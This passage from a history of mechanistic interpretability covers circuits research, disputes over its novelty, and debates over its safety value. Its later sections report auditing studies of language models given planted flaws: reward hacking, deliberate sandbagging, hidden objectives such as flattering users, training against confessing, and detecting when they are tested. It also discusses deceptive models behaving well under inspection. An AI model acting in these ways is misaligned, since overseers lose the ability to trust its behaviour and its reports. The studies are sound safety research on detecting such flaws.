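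A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied such graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Amodei gives the example of asking the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers also saw the model plan rhymes ahead in poems and use the same concepts in different languages.

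These graphs look much like the car circuit, but they support narrower claims. The weights in the car circuit apply to every image, whereas each graph describes a single prompt. The graphs also describe an approximate substitute for the original MLPs, not the exact replacement that Goh had wanted in 2019. Anthropic's researchers examined this weakness in August 2025, using a toy model of how transcoders can go wrong. A week earlier, they had extended the graphs to explain why attention heads attend to particular positions.

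Two other ideas from the Clarity team returned. "Model diffing", the comparison of two networks by their concepts, was the subject of a series of Anthropic papers from 2024 on. Amodei describes an exercise very similar to the team's old auditing game. One group gave a model a harmful tendency, such as exploiting a loophole in a task, and other groups tried to discover it. Several succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. Amodei doesn't say whether those groups would have failed without the tools.

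### Anthropic's work in 2026

Anthropic's researchers continued to use features and weights in 2026. In the May issue of *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether changing the feature will alter the model's behavior. The circuits team had similarly studied the outgoing weights of curve detectors to see how the network used them. The June issue presented a new version of the sparse autoencoder.

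Other work relied less on people reading weights. In May the company's researchers trained Claude to translate its own internal activations into ordinary language. The results are much easier to read, but the explanations come from a network that nobody fully understands. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) had already raised this concern about using AI to check the safety of AI, though he thought interpretability might need such help to keep up.

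In July, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reported that Claude has a small set of representations that it can describe, control and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares this set to the small part of brain activity that people can put into words. A neuroscience theory developed by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux inspired much of the work, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

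The researchers found these representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* that the lens measures the average effect of each internal activation on what the model eventually writes, across many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, so the tool is distantly related to the saliency maps of 2013, which also use gradients but each cover one photograph and start from its pixels.

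### What carried over from image networks

Researchers described language models in almost the same basic terms as image models. *Toy Models of Superposition* still treats features as properties of the input that a network represents by directions, and its examples include curve detectors and floppy ear detectors. Researchers also still aimed to trace circuits through the weights. The detailed work on attention was new, since InceptionV1 has no attention heads, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that the circuits approach needed to be "significantly rethought". They said that most of their mathematical observations were not new in themselves and that many had appeared in earlier papers on transformers.

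Attention is also related to the convolutions used in image networks. A convolutional network has a separate set of weights for each relative position, such as one step to the left, while a transformer has a separate set for each head. A head that always attends to the previous token does the same job as the weights for one step to the left. Elhage and colleagues showed that any convolution can be rewritten as a set of heads that each attend to a fixed relative position. Induction heads differ because the position they attend to depends on the text.

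The claim of universality gained some support. The circuits team had seen curve detectors in four image networks, and induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues trained. However, those language models had similar designs and came from one company. Olsson's team also found signs that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, builds its induction heads differently, using information about token positions instead of a record of the previous token. Different models can therefore have the same feature but different circuits, a possibility that *Zoom In* had left open.

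Olah hoped that other discoveries from vision would carry over to language models, such as families of related features like InceptionV1's curve detectors. In *Interpretability Dreams* he pointed to a possible equivalent, a family of neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. He expected to find much more such organization, but thought superposition was hiding it.

Feature visualization did not carry over as easily. It works by changing pixels a tiny amount at a time, and words can't be changed that way. Researchers instead read passages that strongly activate a neuron or feature. Olah didn't think this made neurons with clear meanings harder to recognize in language models. He also found it an advantage over images that he could edit a sentence and watch the activation change as he typed.

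## Disputes over novelty and over the safety purpose, 2021 to 2026

When Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, other researchers had been studying how such models worked internally for at least five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both come from language processing, think the circuits approach was new in computer vision, but they argue that in language it continued the work of an existing community that the newcomers did not engage with.

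### What language-processing researchers already had

Language-processing researchers were publishing detailed studies of how neural networks handle grammar by 2016. Their workshop, BlackBoxNLP, began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020 the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference, a year before Anthropic published its first paper on transformers.

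One of their main tools was the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a network's activations. A probe for nouns might compute

probability of "noun" = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at a word, w and b are learned in training, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Kim's team used a similar classifier in 2017 to find a direction for stripes in image networks. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about nouns, but not that the network uses it. Critics also found that many probes seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones, a problem similar to one Adebayo's team found in saliency maps.

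Other language researchers linked single neurons to sentiment, grammar or bias, and many checked their findings by intervening on the network. One such intervention is activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The Louvre is in" with "Paris" and "The Prado is in" with "Madrid". A researcher saves an activation from the first run and inserts it at the same place in the second run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that activation carried information about which city to name.

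Activation patching is the clearest case of misplaced credit. Neel Nanda, who worked on Anthropic's first transformer papers and now leads a team at Google DeepMind, wrote a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability in 2022. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, but classed that paper as non-mechanistic. Two other teams had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

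Much of the other evidence for rediscovery comes from social media. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP, complained that a paper on controlling language models through their representations ignored about five years of earlier work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again." These posts are good evidence that the two groups read different papers, but weaker evidence about who discovered what, which depends on comparing the papers.

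Induction heads are the main counterexample to the claim that mechanistic interpretability was not new. Language researchers had already described single attention heads that behaved predictably, but Anthropic's researchers explained how two heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this went beyond earlier work and say it excited the older community of language researchers.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

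The word "mechanistic" now has four meanings, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. A probing study of nouns from 2018 shows how much they differ:

| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic | The 2018 probing study |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations | No, unless it also intervened on the network |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals | Yes |
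| Narrow cultural | Research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community | No |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes |

Under the narrow cultural meaning, the same study would count as mechanistic interpretability if someone who entered research through AI safety had done it. Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it because they don't explain how a model recognizes that a text is repeating itself.

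The term's technical meaning loosened as the community grew. Olah had introduced it partly to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, but by 2024 researchers who called their work mechanistic were again using gradients to score a network's parts. In his guide, Nanda avoided a strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. This is a reasonable defense of having a separate community, since a group with its own taste may well ask questions that others neglect, but it does not address a charge of rediscovery, which concerns the results.

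### Culture, venues and money

Many of the newcomers had no background in language processing, and some had none in machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that arguments about existential risk from language models often drew them in. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their research on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety opposed publication because they feared it would help others build more dangerous systems. Many language researchers didn't know that this community was growing.

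The newcomers later began to publish at general machine learning conferences, but they still mostly avoided venues specializing in natural language processing. BlackBoxNLP invited some of them to a panel in 2023, where Nanda acknowledged the gap. The ACL's restrictions on posting drafts, since lifted, had deterred some people.

The new community also had its own training programs and funding. Since 2021, many people from outside machine learning have entered the field through MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers and is supported by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Saphra and Wiegreffe also report that charities linked to effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability.

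This funding is much stronger evidence of a safety influence than anything in the funding of the early vision papers. It arrived when the circuits work was already under way, so it explains the field's growth after 2020 better than its origin. It also gave established language researchers a reason to call their work mechanistic, so the label became a poor guide to researchers' motives.

Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older of the two communities, and they wrote about events only a few years old. But they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, and say both groups share curiosity, a sense of social responsibility and a wish for better tools.

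### Criticism from within AI safety

Some people who cared about AI safety made similar complaints. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks and judged interpretability research "largely unproductive." They thought researchers too often treated a plausible explanation as a conclusion, showed only their best examples and tested methods on small networks. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Tilman Räuker's part in the survey.

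They wanted researchers to explain neurons or tasks chosen at random or by someone trying to make the method fail. They also endorsed an earlier proposal to hide a flaw in a network and see whether a method helps people find it. Adebayo's team had run a similar test on saliency maps in 2020.

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, criticized safety researchers more directly in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (Casper, 2023). He pointed out that only one of the survey's 21 subsections on methods was about circuits, and only four relied heavily on work from the safety community. He had often heard people in that community advise beginners to start projects instead of reading widely, and he thought this led them to repeat and rename existing work.

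His main example was superposition. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described "entangled" representations in 2012, and many papers on the subject followed. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues studied words with several meanings, which they called polysemous, and described the vectors for such words as superpositions. A vector for "bank" might be roughly

bank ≈ 0.7 × (money sense) + 0.3 × (river sense)

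The circuits team used nearly the same two terms for neurons and features as earlier research had, but Casper found that *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In* hardly discussed that research. He thought *Toy Models of Superposition* covered related work much more thoroughly.

Casper is right that the vocabulary and the general idea already existed. But an earlier use of "superposition" for word vectors does not reduce the novelty of the car circuit, or of the finding in *Toy Models* that small networks mix features when those features are rare.

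Casper also argued that reverse engineering a network is much like translating between programming languages or automatically writing a program from examples of what it should do. Computer scientists already knew that both tasks are hard, and he expected hand-made explanations of simple circuits to be little help with complicated ones. A reader replied that "reinventing" was far too strong a word and that solutions to toy problems have often led to useful theories. Casper agreed about toy problems in general, but said that six years of circuits research had shown no clear trend toward tools that engineers would choose. Another reader saw value in reframing old ideas, and a third pointed to another possible duplication, in methods for testing causal explanations.

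### The argument over usefulness

Amodei's safety argument for interpretability is that developers can't rely on testing a system's behavior to reveal deception, because a deceptive system would try to behave well. He compares such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI, and in 2025 he thought researchers could probably develop it within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, but he worried that very powerful AI might come first.

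Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) had already attacked this line of reasoning in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He argued that some simpler method would probably work better for almost any safety goal. If a company announced that it had found deception in a language model, he would expect the company to have found it by ordinary prompting.

Segerie also doubted that a complete list of a network's features would show whether it was dangerous. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a system that plans violence or to one that recognizes weapons in photographs. His most serious objection came from Hubinger, who had pointed out that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. Similarly, a factory robot has no plan for a jungle, but it would still do something if it were placed in one.

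This objection is a problem for any method that resembles a brain scan. A scan might detect a plan the model is carrying out, but not a tendency to form one in a situation that hasn't arisen. Researchers would have to work out that tendency from the weights. This would take the complete reverse engineering that the circuits team had in mind, which it had achieved only for small parts of a network.

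Several people replied to Segerie. Richard Ngo wrote that the uses of a breakthrough are very hard to foresee, and that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before understanding it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind regarded interpretability as a bet on new abilities that other safety methods could use. Hubinger commented on Segerie's post that the alternatives for dealing with deception were even harder.

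Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the criticism. He thought mechanistic interpretability would have to explain nearly all of a model's performance to be useful, and estimated that the curve detector work had explained about 50%. That figure is worse than it sounds, because the first improvements in performance take much less training than the last ones. He guessed that achieving half the performance gain might take well under a tenth of the training.

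Segerie thought too many beginners were choosing interpretability over other safety work, and Ngo agreed that this was probably true. Someone who had run the ARENA training program said its students chose interpretability because they spent a lot of time around people doing interesting research in it, and because the projects were good engineering practice. So even people who entered through safety programs sometimes chose interpretability for reasons other than a belief that it was the best way to make AI safe.

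In a later review of the post, Segerie withdrew some of his claims. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he no longer thought useful results would be too dangerous to publish. But he still could not name a mechanistic technique that did better than older methods at a realistic task outside interpretability.

Segerie found one application impressive. In 2023 researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players, who found them useful. This is close to the test Filan had proposed for microscope AI, though in chess instead of Go. Segerie objected that AlphaZero chooses actions, while the networks in Olah's proposal only make predictions, and that future AI systems might teach people such concepts directly.

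### Google DeepMind changes direction

Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) mentioned this decision in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, where they argued that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behavior. Nanda, whose team was affected, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. He saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what an AI system was thinking.

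Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had been disappointed by its own and others' progress in reverse engineering. Existing techniques also did not work well on the behavior that mattered most by then, that of large models acting in complex environments and reasoning at length. The team now chose a safety problem first, measured its progress on a practical test task, and tried simple methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, before complicated ones.

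Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cited Anthropic's study of whether a Claude Sonnet model detected that it was being tested. The researchers got better results from steering (adding a chosen direction to a model's activations) than from more complex methods.

DeepMind's researchers still wanted to make AI safer, but they gave up on complete reverse engineering because they no longer thought it was the best way to do that. Someone who studied circuits mainly out of curiosity would have had less reason to stop. Saphra and Wiegreffe had foreseen something like this in 2024, when they wrote that the safety community might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability and withdraw some of its funding.

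Others thought the change was a mistake. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that looking inside a model takes extra effort, so researchers who judge it only by whether it beats simpler methods will keep what passes that test and lose the work that produces understanding. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford language researcher Christopher Potts answers people who would rather improve models now and analyze them later. He finds their caution reasonable, but thinks they should still hope that someone else is doing the analysis.

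### Searching models for planted flaws

In 2019 Olah's team played an auditing game in which one researcher hid a flaw in a network and another searched for it. The game offered a way to test some of these claims. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger version on a language model, which was the exercise Amodei described. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), they trained the model with a flawed reward system that it could exploit. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) recounts that separate teams then looked for the hidden objective with interpretability and prompting tools. Several teams succeeded, but a test with one model and a handful of teams can't show how much each tool helped.

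*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set stricter rules for a later experiment, on models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. A red team of three or four people prepared the models, and a blue team of the same size investigated them without knowing how they had been trained. To win outright, the blue team had to assign every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every other model no more than 50%. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. These rules prevented the blue team from winning by accusing every model.

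In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They chose 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a particular country. They planted each behavior in two ways, with sample conversations that displayed it and with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

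The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Each tool got 16 attempts at every model:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Imitation of the user's side of a chat, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
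| Forced openings for the model's answers, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The best prompting tool reached 86.6% on the same models, probably because a model trained on thousands of descriptions of its own behavior will readily continue one. On models trained on conversations, the internal tools made almost no difference.

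These results support Segerie's claim that simpler methods usually work better, at least for this kind of flaw. But in this experiment the investigator could provoke the bad behavior and watch it happen. Olah's team had forbidden this in the 2019 rules, because the flaws that worried them might appear only in situations nobody had tested.

The sparse autoencoder tool also used activations from just 50 general prompts. If a model favors a certain country only when someone mentions it, those prompts may never have activated the relevant features. This is the same problem as in Hubinger's factory robot example, and it suggests that researchers who inspect a model's internals still have to guess which situations matter.

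Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes failed to use helpful evidence from its tools. In some cases it rarely called the tool, and in others it couldn't separate the evidence from noise or turn it into a hypothesis. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools. Still, these results would disappoint anyone who hoped in 2019 that interpretability would win such games.

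### What researchers said they were doing in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the two communities overlapped a good deal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had authors from AI companies, safety organizations and universities, including Casper and Martin Wattenberg, who had come to interpretability from data visualization.

The meaning of the term continued to widen. In 2026 people in AI safety were warning newcomers that "mechanistic interpretability" in older texts meant reverse engineering, which many now called "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. The plain term had come to include almost any use of a model's activations or weights to explain or predict its behavior. When someone objected that a simple probe has nothing to do with mechanisms, another person cited the posters at that year's ICML workshop as proof that researchers used the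 term this way. A 2022 prediction that mechanistic interpretability would detect deception was therefore probably about much more demanding research than the term suggests today.

In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat complete reverse engineering as one of six directions for the field, another being the pragmatic approach that DeepMind's team adopted. They mainly ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They report that safety motivates many studies in the field, but find it unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioral tests miss. They also warn that a partial explanation can create false confidence and that money spent on interpretability is not available for other safety work.

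Saphra and Sara Hooker helped write the survey. Hooker had helped to show in 2017 that shifting an image's pixel values could change some saliency maps. Yoshua Bengio, one of the survey's senior advisers, had co-written the 2009 report that introduced activation maximization. That report gave no safety reason for looking inside networks. The survey he was advising by 2026 opens by calling AI safety one of the defining challenges of the time.
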